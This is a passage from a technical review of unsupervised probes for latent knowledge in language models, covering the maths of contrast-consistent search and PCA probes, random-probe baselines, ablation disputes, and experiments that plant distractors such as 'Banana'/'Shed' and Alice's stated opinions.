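On a small training set, a linear probe has nearly the same freedom. The 600 training pairs that Burns and colleagues drew from most datasets give 1,200 hidden states. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, these are usually independent enough for some *w* to produce almost any set of scores. The only restriction comes from normalisation, which makes the "Yes" scores add up to 0 and the "No" scores add up to 0. Any sorting that uses both answers can satisfy this, so a linear probe can bring the training loss for that sorting arbitrarily close to 0. An arbitrary sorting would not generalise to new questions, but a distractor that the model represents could, just as truth does.

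The result of training then depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the prompt, the optimiser and the model. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that these favour a model's knowledge, and in their experiments the methods often found features that the researchers had planted. Burns suggested that only a few features would meet the consistency requirement, so one could list them and identify the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly as consistent as the model's own. Nobody has counted such features, and the theorems do not settle how many a language model is likely to contain.

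### Why CCS and PCA often agree

The earlier formula for the variance that PCA maximises used *A* = *w*·*x*⁺ and *B* = *w*·*x*⁻, the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. Normalisation gives both scores an average of 0, so the formula becomes

mean (*A* − *B*)² = mean *A*² + mean *B*² − 2 mean (*AB*).

The first two terms reward confidence, and the last rewards consistency.

The CCS loss contains nearly the same quantities. When scores are small, σ(*z*) is close to ½ + *z*/4. With *b* = 0, the consistency loss is then about (*A* + *B*)²/16. In the original confidence loss, the smaller probability is about ½ + min(*A*, *B*)/4, and its square is about ¼ + min(*A*, *B*)/4. Since min(*A*, *B*) equals ½(*A* + *B*) − ½|*A* − *B*| and *A* + *B* averages 0, the average confidence loss comes to about

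¼ − ⅛ mean |*A* − *B*|.

So while the scores are small, CCS gains most from directions with large differences within pairs. The consistency penalty matters less here because it contains only squares of small numbers. PCA also favours directions with large differences, but it squares them. The two methods diverge as the scores grow and σ flattens out, because a longer *w* then adds little confidence for pairs whose probabilities are already extreme.

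Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. In every case they examined, the actual agreement was higher than the rate calculated this way. They conclude that the consistency condition does little, since they take PCA to ignore it. But the decomposition shows that PCA rewards consistency too, which undermines their reasoning. Measuring how much the condition contributes requires varying it separately.

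EleutherAI gave the confidence and consistency terms separate weights. It used the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to make errors for Bob. The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, settings with the confidence term and without the consistency term reached an AUROC of 0.648. Equal weights, which amount to the PCA probe, gave 0.611, and a supervised difference-in-means probe gave 0.63. The confidence term helped and the consistency term did harm, although the researchers had suspected that the confidence term was useless because it lacked a principled justification. All the effects were small, and the contrast pairs put an answer at the end of the prompt, a format the models had not seen during their special training.

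### The pull towards high variance

Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each of the two CCS loss terms alone. They used the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, 30 random starts and five datasets on which full CCS does well. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
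| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Dropping the consistency loss lowers accuracy by at most 6 points, while dropping the confidence loss lowers it by 26 to 35. If the confidence loss only excluded the useless probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5, other ways of excluding that probe should work as well. Schouten and Bloem tested two of them together (last column). They fixed the length of *w* at 1, so that it could not shrink to zero, and removed all directions along which the training activations do not vary, but accuracy stayed low.

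The remaining problem is directions along which the activations vary only a little. Both scores are close to 0 and both probabilities are close to 0.5, so the probabilities add up to about 1 and the consistency loss is nearly 0, regardless of what the direction represents. The confidence loss penalizes these directions, because the probabilities can only move away from 0.5 if the scores are large, and for a *w* of fixed length that requires a direction with high variance. On the film reviews, probes trained for consistency alone were almost orthogonal to the leading principal components of the activations. Probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component, and full CCS lay in between.

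High variance helps on these datasets because contrast pairs are built to make truth vary, but it is not a reliable sign of truth in general. The symmetric confidence loss, which Schouten and Bloem used, rewards the larger of |*A*| and |*B*|, so even a feature that both texts share can satisfy it. A supervised probe can have the opposite problem and rely on low-variance noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that ordinary least squares, which fits a weighted sum of activations to labels, tends to do this unless the weights are constrained. That argument does not assume that the directions a network uses have high variance.

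### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem propose judging a direction's consistency relative to the size of its scores. Suppose a pair scores 3 and −2.7 along one direction and 0.05 and −0.02 along another. The sums are 0.3 and 0.03, so the second direction is more consistent by the measure in the CCS loss. But its sum is 60% of its larger score, compared with 10% for the first direction. A direction has high relative contrast consistency if the sums *A* + *B* vary little compared with *A* and *B*.

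One way to make the comparison is to subtract:

mean (*A* + *B*)² − mean (*A*² + *B*²) = 2 mean (*AB*).

The best direction makes this number as negative as possible. Starting from the differences *A* − *B*, which should vary more than *A* and *B*, gives the same direction because the corresponding expression is −2 mean (*AB*). This expression is the consistency term from the decomposition of PCA, without the confidence terms.

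To find the direction, collect the *n* normalised "Yes" activations as the rows of a matrix *X*⁺ and the "No" activations as the rows of *X*⁻. Then −2 mean (*AB*) equals *w*ᵀ*S**w*, where

*S* = −(*X*⁺ᵀ*X*⁻ + *X*⁻ᵀ*X*⁺)/*n*.

If *w* maximises *w*ᵀ*S**w* among vectors of length 1, then for some λ the derivative of *w*ᵀ*S**w* − λ(*w*ᵀ*w* − 1) is zero, which gives *S**w* = λ*w*. So *w* is an eigenvector of *S*, and multiplying both sides by *w*ᵀ shows that *w*ᵀ*S**w* equals the eigenvalue λ. The solution is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Finding it requires no random starts, but its sign is ambiguous.

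In the example with cats, Paris and the sum, the eigenvectors are the two axes. The horizontal axis, which represents truth, has an eigenvalue of 16. The vertical axis has an eigenvalue of −2.67, and the negative sign means the two texts of a pair tend to score alike along it.

A second version divides instead of subtracting:

mean (*A* − *B*)² / mean (*A*² + *B*²).

This ratio is 2 if the scores are always exactly opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always equal. In the example, it is 2 for the horizontal axis and 0.2 for the vertical one. Unlike the first version, it ignores the size of the scores. It needs plenty of data, because many directions can reach 2 by chance when there are more axes than activations. Schouten and Bloem found that the two versions had similar accuracy. Both matched CCS almost exactly where CCS gave stable results, and elsewhere they mostly fell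 between its best and worst runs.

The eigenvalues also help indicate whether a dataset's contrast pairs isolate a single feature. If they do, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for the Amazon reviews. On COPA, where the answers differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, two eigenvalues stand out. On SNLI, they decline gradually. The variance was consistently spread across more eigenvalues on the datasets where the accuracy of CCS depended on its random start. Experimenters can therefore use the eigenvalues to detect several contrasting features without labels, but not to identify which feature is truth.

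Schouten and Bloem had hoped to separate the direction that best classifies texts from the direction along which a false text's activation would have to move to become that of its true counterpart. These can differ when another feature is correlated with truth, because the classifying direction may tilt to compensate for that feature, while moving along the second direction should change only truth. In principle, the sums *A* + *B* give the first direction and the differences *A* − *B* give the second. But both lead to the same eigenvectors, so the method cannot separate the two directions.

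The loss that Fry and colleagues built to imitate CCS, called the midpoint-displacement loss, connects these objectives. Written in terms of *A* and *B*, with λ as its setting (unrelated to the eigenvalue above), it becomes

(2λ − 1) mean (*A*² + *B*²) + 2 mean (*AB*).

Minimising this gives PCA at λ = 0 and the subtractive eigenproblem at λ = ½. At λ = 1 only the sums count, as in CCS without its confidence loss. Fry and colleagues found that the λ that best imitated CCS was at least 0.9 on every dataset and model. The dimensions of the problem may explain how the confidence loss can be important even though this λ is so high. With 600 training pairs and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, there are at least 425 independent directions along which every training pair's sum is exactly 0. The consistency part is 0 for all of them, so even a small reward for large differences determines which one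 is selected. The most accurate λ was often close to 0 or 1. Using it raised average accuracy from 71% for CCS to 76%, but Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose it.

### A worked example of distribution shift

These results make it possible to calculate how a PCA probe behaves when the data change. Suppose each contrast pair offers two answers, one true and one false, and one of them is also more pleasant than the other. Let *t* be 1 if the first answer is the true one and −1 if the second is. Let *s* be 1 if the first answer is the more pleasant one and −1 otherwise. The difference between the two activations has a truth coordinate and a pleasantness coordinate at right angles to it:

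*c* = (*at*, *bs*).

In the training data, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, both values of *t* and *s* are equally common, and their correlation is 0.5. The true answer is then the more pleasant one in 75% of the pairs. The variances are *a*² = 9 and *b*² = 4, and the covariance is 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3, so PCA works with the matrix that has rows (9, 3) and (3, 4). The angle θ between its first principal component and the truth axis satisfies

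tan 2θ = 2 × 3/(9 − 4) = 1.2,

which gives θ ≈ 25°. The probe's direction is about (0.91, 0.42).

When the first answer is true and pleasant, the score is 3 × 0.91 + 2 × 0.42 ≈ 3.6. When it is true and unpleasant, the score is 2.7 − 0.8 ≈ 1.9. The two cases with a false first answer give the same numbers with a minus sign. The probe therefore classifies every training pair correctly, so the tilt can't be detected from its training accuracy.

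Now suppose the new data have much stronger differences in pleasantness, with *b* = 8, and the correlation is −0.5, so that the true answer is usually the less pleasant one. A true, unpleasant first answer scores 2.7 − 3.4 ≈ −0.7, on the wrong side of 0. The probe is right only when the true answer is also the pleasant one, in 25% of the pairs. Neither change would have done this much damage alone:

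| Test data | *b* | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Correlation reversed | 2 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Distractor stronger | 8 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Both changes | 8 | −0.5 | 25% |

The errors begin once *b* exceeds about 6.4. Since *a* = 3 in all four cases, the model represents truth equally clearly in each, and the errors come entirely from the direction the method found. An experimenter who used the test data to pick the better sign would report 75% accuracy in the last case and miss the reversal.

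Refitting PCA on the new data gives a first component within 12° of the pleasantness axis, so it doesn't recover truth. With the sign that gives higher accuracy, this component classifies 75% of the pairs correctly by labelling the unpleasant answer as true.

If truth and pleasantness are uncorrelated, their covariance is 0 and the principal components are the two axes. PCA returns the truth axis when *a* is larger than *b* and the pleasantness axis when *b* is larger. With *a* = 3, a small change in the training data, from *b* = 2.9 to *b* = 3.1, takes the probe from perfect accuracy to chance. The switch can also happen because truth becomes weaker. If 99% of the pairs have the same correct answer, normalisation shrinks the effective value of *a* from 3 to about 0.6.

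The consistency requirement cannot separate truth from pleasantness here, because both reverse within each pair. If the two activations are *c*/2 and −*c*/2, their scores are exactly opposite along every direction. The subtractive eigenproblem then gives the same answer as PCA, and the ratio is 2 in all directions. CCS can push its loss towards 0 along almost any direction by making *w* longer, as the first theorem would suggest, so the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

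Labels reduce the tilt in this example but don't remove it. A supervised difference-in-means probe trained on the original data would find the direction (3, 1), which lies 18° from truth. It would still classify all the shifted pairs correctly and would fail only if *b* rose above 9.

Labels cannot help a probe separate truth from another feature when the two are perfectly correlated in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this case for supervised probes, using "ally" trials in which the prescribed answer, the one the model is supposed to give, is always true. Labels for truth and labels for the prescribed answer are identical on these trials, so they cannot show which of the two a probe has learned, even if the fitting procedure always returns the same direction. Only "rival" trials, where the prescribed answer is always false, can distinguish the two. A probe that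 follows the prescribed answer would rank those trials in reverse and have an AUROC below 0.5, although the activations might still contain information about truth.

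## Baselines and ablations on the original datasets

Choosing the better sign raises the score of even a random probe, so the 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline for the average accuracy of 71%. Burns and colleagues did not measure how much a random probe gains this way. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) added the random-probe baseline and also tested whether CCS finds one particular direction or just one of many.

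Roger used two of the original models, UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate, and he ran every experiment with ten random starts.

### Random probes

Roger built random probes by drawing a starting direction for CCS and skipping the training. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

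This may seem surprising, since a random direction in a space with 1,024 axes is almost perpendicular to the truth direction. However, it is almost perpendicular to everything else too. Suppose truth contributes ±*a* to the difference within each pair, and all other features together have variance *V*, spread over many directions and unrelated to truth. Along a random direction in *d* dimensions, the truth part of the score has a typical size of *a*/√*d* and the rest has a typical size of √(*V*/*d*). The dimension cancels out, leaving only the ratio of *a* to √*V*. If the remaining variation is roughly normal, the average accuracy with the better sign is

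½ + (1/π) arcsin √*s*, where *s* = *a*²/(*a*² + *V*)

is the salience of truth. A salience of 1% gives 53%, 10% gives 60% and 50% gives 75%. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of random probes measures how salient truth is in the contrast pairs.

A CCS author replied to Roger that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' results support that doubt. The table shows their accuracies in percent, averaged over five of the original datasets.

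| Activations | Random probe | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64 | 69 | 74 | 88 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| DeBERTa | 73 | 77 | 86 | 91 |
| GPT-Neo | 56 | 55 | 57 | 76 |
| Average | 64 | 71 | 73 | 87 |

On the UnifiedQA encoder, the accuracy of random probes ranged from 79% on film reviews to 52% on news topics. Guessing would also give 52%, because choosing the better sign on 400 test questions adds about two points on average to the expected 50%.

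How successful the methods look depends on the baseline. CCS closes 57% of the accuracy gap between 50% and the supervised probe, but only 31% of the gap between the random probes and the supervised probe. The PCA probe closes 41% of that second gap. On GPT-Neo, training did not improve CCS's accuracy, even though the supervised probe was 20 points more accurate than the random one.

### One probe for all datasets, or twenty

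Burns and colleagues mostly trained a separate probe for each dataset. Roger trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and it was about as accurate as the separate probes. Burns and colleagues had found the same on their full collection, where accuracy averaged 71.5% with joint training and 71.2% with separate training. For T0, which they left out of those averages, joint training raised accuracy from 77.6% to 84.8%.

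CCS therefore finds more than an unrelated quirk in each dataset. But the joint probe was trained on unlabelled examples from every dataset on which Roger tested it, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new kind of data. The probe could also combine several narrower directions, as a supervised probe trained on many datasets could.

Roger then tested whether the direction was unique by training twenty CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Nora Belrose had suggested this procedure, which he called Recursive CCS. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the joint probes went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

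Burns had hoped that a few bits of extra information would pick out a model's beliefs from a short list of candidates. Choosing one item from a list of twenty takes only about 4.3 bits. But Roger reports that combinations of the directions often work as well. If each direction can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

Next, Roger used labels to find the difference-in-means direction, the vector from the average false activation to the average true one, and subtracted each activation's component along it. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised linear probes then fell to about 50%, which is chance, whereas removing the CCS direction had barely affected the next probe.

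### The dispute over redundancy

Roger at first concluded that the twenty good directions were not due to redundancy in the data, since removing a single direction destroyed them all. A commenter objected, and a simplified version of the objection needs only two axes. Every true text is at (1, 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the horizontal coordinate classifies every text correctly, and after that coordinate is removed, so does a probe that uses only the vertical one. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) instead moves every point to (0, 0). The data are redundant because the two coordinates are always equal, yet removing one direction erases everything. With twenty axes, the same construction gives twenty perpendicular probes.

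Roger replied that the word has two meanings. The data have what he called high correlation redundancy, because many directions carry the same information. They lack high ablation redundancy, which would mean that the information survives the removal of any single direction. The commenter answered that the second property concerns whether a feature is linear. If a feature equals *v*·*x* plus a constant, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then the direction to remove is Σ*v*. Any *w* perpendicular to it satisfies

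Cov(*w*·*x*, *v*·*x*) = *w*ᵀΣ*v* = 0,

so no remaining direction is correlated with the feature. In the example, every entry of Σ is 1. Starting from the horizontal probe *v* = (1, 0), the formula gives Σ*v* = (1, 1), the diagonal. For a true-or-false feature, Σ*v* always points along the difference in means, which is why Roger's ablation worked.

The ablation result therefore comes more from algebra than from anything specific to language models. Another commenter reproduced it with artificial data in which two separate coordinates each predicted the label. Removing the difference in means makes the true and false averages equal along every direction, which usually prevents a linear classifier from separating the two groups, but not always. For example, if nine true texts score 1 and one scores −9, while nine false texts score −1 and one scores 9, both averages are 0, but a threshold at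 0 is still 90% accurate.

The CCS author read the experiment more optimistically. Many boundaries can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, so the twenty probes might all sort the questions in nearly the same way. If so, the model would in practice have only one truth-like feature. He proposed using the difference between the means of the two groups predicted by CCS as a new direction, which would require no labels.

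Neither side measured how often the twenty probes agree. Probes that are 92% and 91% accurate on the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them, so agreement there would prove little. Agreement on different data would be more informative. Directions that are copies of a single feature should succeed or fail together, while directions for different features that happen to coincide with the right answers in these datasets can disagree on others. The ablation cannot distinguish these cases, because removing the difference in means would erase the directions in both.

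### The loss on new questions

If CCS finds a truth-like feature, the probe's probabilities should be confident and consistent on new questions as well. Roger tested this by computing the CCS loss on the test set. For comparison, he used a trivial probe that gives every text the same probability *p*. Its loss is

*L*(*p*) = (2*p* − 1)² + *p*² = 5*p*² − 4*p* + 1.

The derivative, 10*p* − 4, is zero at *p* = 0.4, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A probe with a CCS loss above 0.2 therefore does worse on that loss than one that ignores the activations and always outputs 0.4. Roger found that trained probes sometimes exceeded 0.2 on the test set.

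Such a probe can still be accurate. Suppose it gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.99 and the "No" text 0.90, rating two contradictory answers as almost certainly true. The consistency loss is 0.89² ≈ 0.79 and the confidence loss is 0.90² = 0.81. The total is 1.60, eight times the loss of the trivial probe. But the probe's answer is "Yes", because 0.99 is larger than 0.90, and that may well be right.

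Roger saw this pattern with UnifiedQA on COPA, the dataset of causes and effects. On the training questions, most averaged probabilities were near 0 or 1, as in a histogram by Burns and colleagues, which also showed training data. On the test questions, many were near 0.5 because the probe had rated both texts of a pair as true or both as false. The original set-up has only 300 training pairs from COPA, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in each of the model's hidden states, so a probe can fit the pairs without finding a consistent feature. Roger's probes already used weight decay, which discourages a long *w*. Without it, the test loss was much worse and accuracy was somewhat lower. He recommended more data or stronger regularisation.

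The CCS author considered accuracy much more important than the loss and did not regard the train-test split as essential. Since CCS needs no labels, one can always add the difficult questions to the training data. This is an advantage over supervised probes, but it doesn't guarantee that truth is the strongest contrasting feature in those questions.

### How closely CCS and the PCA probe match

In the original results, the PCA probe reaches 98% of the average accuracy of CCS, or 97% in an earlier version of the paper. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as evidence that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. But the ratio exaggerates the similarity, since guessing would reach 70% of the accuracy of CCS. They also note that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods would. That test is easy to pass for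 methods that use the same activations, because some questions are harder than others for both.

The averages also hide large differences between CCS and the PCA probe, in both directions. Fry and colleagues found that CCS was 94% accurate on Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, while the PCA probe reached 77%. On news topics with DeBERTa, the PCA probe reached 83% and CCS only 50%, below the random probes' 65%. Fry and colleagues kept the lowest-loss CCS run out of ten, so selecting by loss did not prevent this failure.

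### The choice of token

Schouten and Bloem compared CCS and the PCA probe in the middle layer of Llama-2-7B at two positions, the answer and the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in percent. For CCS, it gives the median of 30 random starts, with the range in brackets.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 |
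| Spanish–English translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 |
| City locations | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 93 (48–94) | 86 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 85 (81–93) | 81 |
| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 47 (47–52) | 49 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 57 (45–68) | 58 |

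When the activations are read at the answer, the accuracies of CCS and the PCA probe are within one percentage point of each other on the first five datasets. At the full stop, one token later, the PCA probe fails on three of these datasets, while CCS stays at 92 to 98%. On the Amazon reviews, as on the city statements, the second principal component still separates true from false, with an accuracy of 92%.

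Both methods are near chance on COPA and RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On COPA, the pleasantness of the answers competes with their plausibility. On RTE, the second principal component at the answer reaches 68%, so the activations contain some information that the first component does not capture. Both methods do better on RTE with other models, such as DeBERTa, with which Fry and colleagues got 81% from CCS and 78% from the PCA probe.

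Roger found that CCS could also depend on the last tokens of the prompt. He added short endings after the answer and read the hidden state at the new last token. UnifiedQA's results hardly changed. In the last layer of GPT-J, adding a full stop did not make CCS less accurate, but adding a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgement made it much less accurate. CCS did better with these endings when he read the activations eight layers earlier.

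Roger's tentative explanation is that the last layer of GPT-J mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next token. After "That's right!", the truth of the earlier statement may no longer matter much for that prediction. But supervised logistic regression worked well at the last layer, and he could not explain why. Truth may have remained linearly readable but become less salient, which would hurt an unsupervised method more than a supervised one.

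### The random start

CCS results depend on the starting point because the loss is non-convex, so training can settle in different minima. Mallen and colleagues used a faster optimiser and found no significant effect on the AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their random starts, rather than only the run with the lowest loss, to show how robust the methods are. In their tests on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, PCA and k-means clustering performed well and varied less than CCS.

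When CCS is accurate, runs from different starting points tend to find similar directions. Roger found this for UnifiedQA and for GPT-J on film reviews, and noted that even a cosine similarity of 0.4 is high in spaces with this many dimensions. But CCS can also find similar directions when it is inaccurate. On RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, Fry and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.97 between CCS probes, with an accuracy of 52%. A supervised probe on the same activations reached 71%, so CCS had repeatedly missed a more accurate direction.

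### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared CCS with a different unsupervised approach, internal coherence maximization (ICM). Burns and Roger are both among the authors. ICM does not look for a direction in the activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from the other labelled examples. The score of a set of labels is

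*U* = α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where *x*ᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, *y*ᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same maths problem, for instance, contradict each other if both have the label "true".

The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions. The experimenters then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

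The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on the other datasets. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the correct labels for the first two datasets and on crowd workers' labels for Alpaca.

| Dataset and task | CCS | ICM | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, despite common misconceptions? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
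| Alpaca: is response A more helpful and harmless than B? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues give CCS an advantage by reporting its accuracy at the best layer and with the better sign for each dataset, as accuracy varied considerably between layers. But ICM fine-tunes the whole model, while CCS fits a linear probe to an unchanged one. The comparison includes neither a random nor a supervised probe, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the CCS objective and how much from the limits of a linear probe.

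Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. Removing the penalty for contradictions made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Like CCS and PCA, ICM depends on salience. It did no better than random guessing on a dataset the researchers built from paired poems, in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

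## Experiments that plant a competing feature

The theorems about the CCS loss do not show which features the methods find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting distractors in the prompts and comparing each probe's answers with both the distractor and the correct answers.

The researchers used T5, FLAN-T5-XXL and Chinchilla. T5, which has 11 billion parameters, was one of the models in the original CCS experiments. FLAN-T5-XXL is a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. Most of the main results come from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds, and for CCS the seeds changed only the probe's starting weights. Besides CCS and the PCA probe, they tested k-means, a standard clustering method, which performed much like PCA throughout.

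Logistic regression, their supervised ceiling, worked well in all the experiments. However, they report its accuracy on its own training data, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit those data even when the activations carry little information. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeats the experiments on smaller models, mainly Mistral-7B, and provides a better check by holding back 30% of the data for testing.

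### Banana and Shed

The first experiment uses film reviews. The ordinary prompt gives a review and then "the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. The modified prompt adds a word after the label, "Banana" in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half, with the same word in both texts of a pair. The words have nothing to do with the reviews, so a probe that sorts the pairs by word gets the sentiment right about half the time.

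All the unsupervised methods were accurate on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the extra words. The PCA probe now accurately sorted the pairs by word. Across seeds, a substantial number of CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, while the rest did not.

The sentiment was still present in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, the pairs formed clear groups by word and fainter groups by sentiment. In Laurito and colleagues' version on Mistral-7B, a supervised probe reached 94% accuracy despite the added words.

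This is a severe test because the planted word is the last token, and the methods use that token's hidden state. Even so, the word was not always the strongest feature. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text, Chinchilla's first principal component tracked the correct choice and the second tracked the word. The PCA probe therefore did well, while some CCS probes found the correct choice and others found the word. FLAN-T5-XXL was generally more resistant to the planted word, though some of its CCS probes also found it. On T5's DBpedia activations, the unsupervised methods were near chance on everything, so they had found neither feature.

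### A stated opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", so the second experiment planted an opinion instead. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, follows the review. Next comes the question "What do you think?", followed by "I think it is positive" in one text of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

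On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS no longer found different features with different random seeds. The results were the same in every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined, so an unlucky choice of layer does not explain them.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how often the prompt repeats Alice's view, from not at all to seven times. For Chinchilla and T5, one statement was enough to make the probes follow Alice. FLAN-T5-XXL needed several, and even with five, some of its CCS probes did not follow her. They suspect that its training on instructions made it more robust.

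According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a speaker in this text would probably give Alice's answer. That makes the label that agrees with Alice the more likely continuation for a model that predicts text. The probes may therefore have found the label that the model predicted, which need not be the one it represents as true of the review.

The effect was weaker in the replication. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes had chance accuracy on the sentiment. Only a few of these predicted Alice's opinion, and most found neither feature. Laurito and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, where Alice's opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than in the original experiment.

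### An implied opinion

In the third experiment, the text does not state Alice's answer to the final question. The task is again to choose between two topics for a short text, and half of the texts are about companies. The prompt starts with three worked examples, all of which Alice answers correctly in the ordinary version. In the modified version, she labels an album correctly and two companies incorrectly, and the prompt includes the explanation that she avoids the answer "Company" because she dislikes capitalism. The final example ends with "Alice says" and one of the two choices.

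A probe that follows this habit is right about the other topics and wrong about companies, which makes it 50% accurate over the whole dataset whichever sign it has. The usual way of choosing the sign would not work, so Farquhar and colleagues chose it using only the questions that were not about companies. An accuracy near zero on the company questions then means the probe gives Alice's answers.

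On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this. They were still accurate on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The PCA probe was much less affected and remained accurate on company questions. But the activations formed four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, so a second feature was also available to the PCA probe.

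Neither of the smaller models showed the effect. On FLAN-T5-XXL, accuracy was high on all topics with both prompts. On T5, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies, even with the ordinary prompt. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS had mostly learned to recognise companies.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of three models. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were accurate on the company questions, a few were near chance and none was near zero. The PCA probe scored 100%. Yet Alice's habit reduced the accuracy of Mistral's direct answers to these questions from 96% to 39%. The probes recovered the right answer from a model that was giving wrong ones, as their inventors had hoped.

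Laurito and colleagues think the difference in size between Mistral and Chinchilla is the most likely explanation. A larger model may represent Alice's habit more distinctly. This is still a guess, because only one model shows the effect.

The CCS probes on Chinchilla also may not have made a mistake. The last line of the prompt is a statement about what Alice says. If Alice always avoids "Company", the text in which she names the wrong topic is the accurate one.

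### Three wordings of a prompt

The last of these experiments used TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and did not plant a feature. It compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt begins with instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given the same instructions.

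On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. True and false answers began to form visible clusters with the other two prompts but not with the default. The differences were less systematic on FLAN-T5-XXL, and on T5 most results were at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected truth would not depend on such details. An instruction to avoid myths is arguably relevant, because it tells the model which standard of truth applies. Either way, choosing a prompt remains a problem when the probe is used on questions that nobody can check, because there are no labels with which to compare the prompts.

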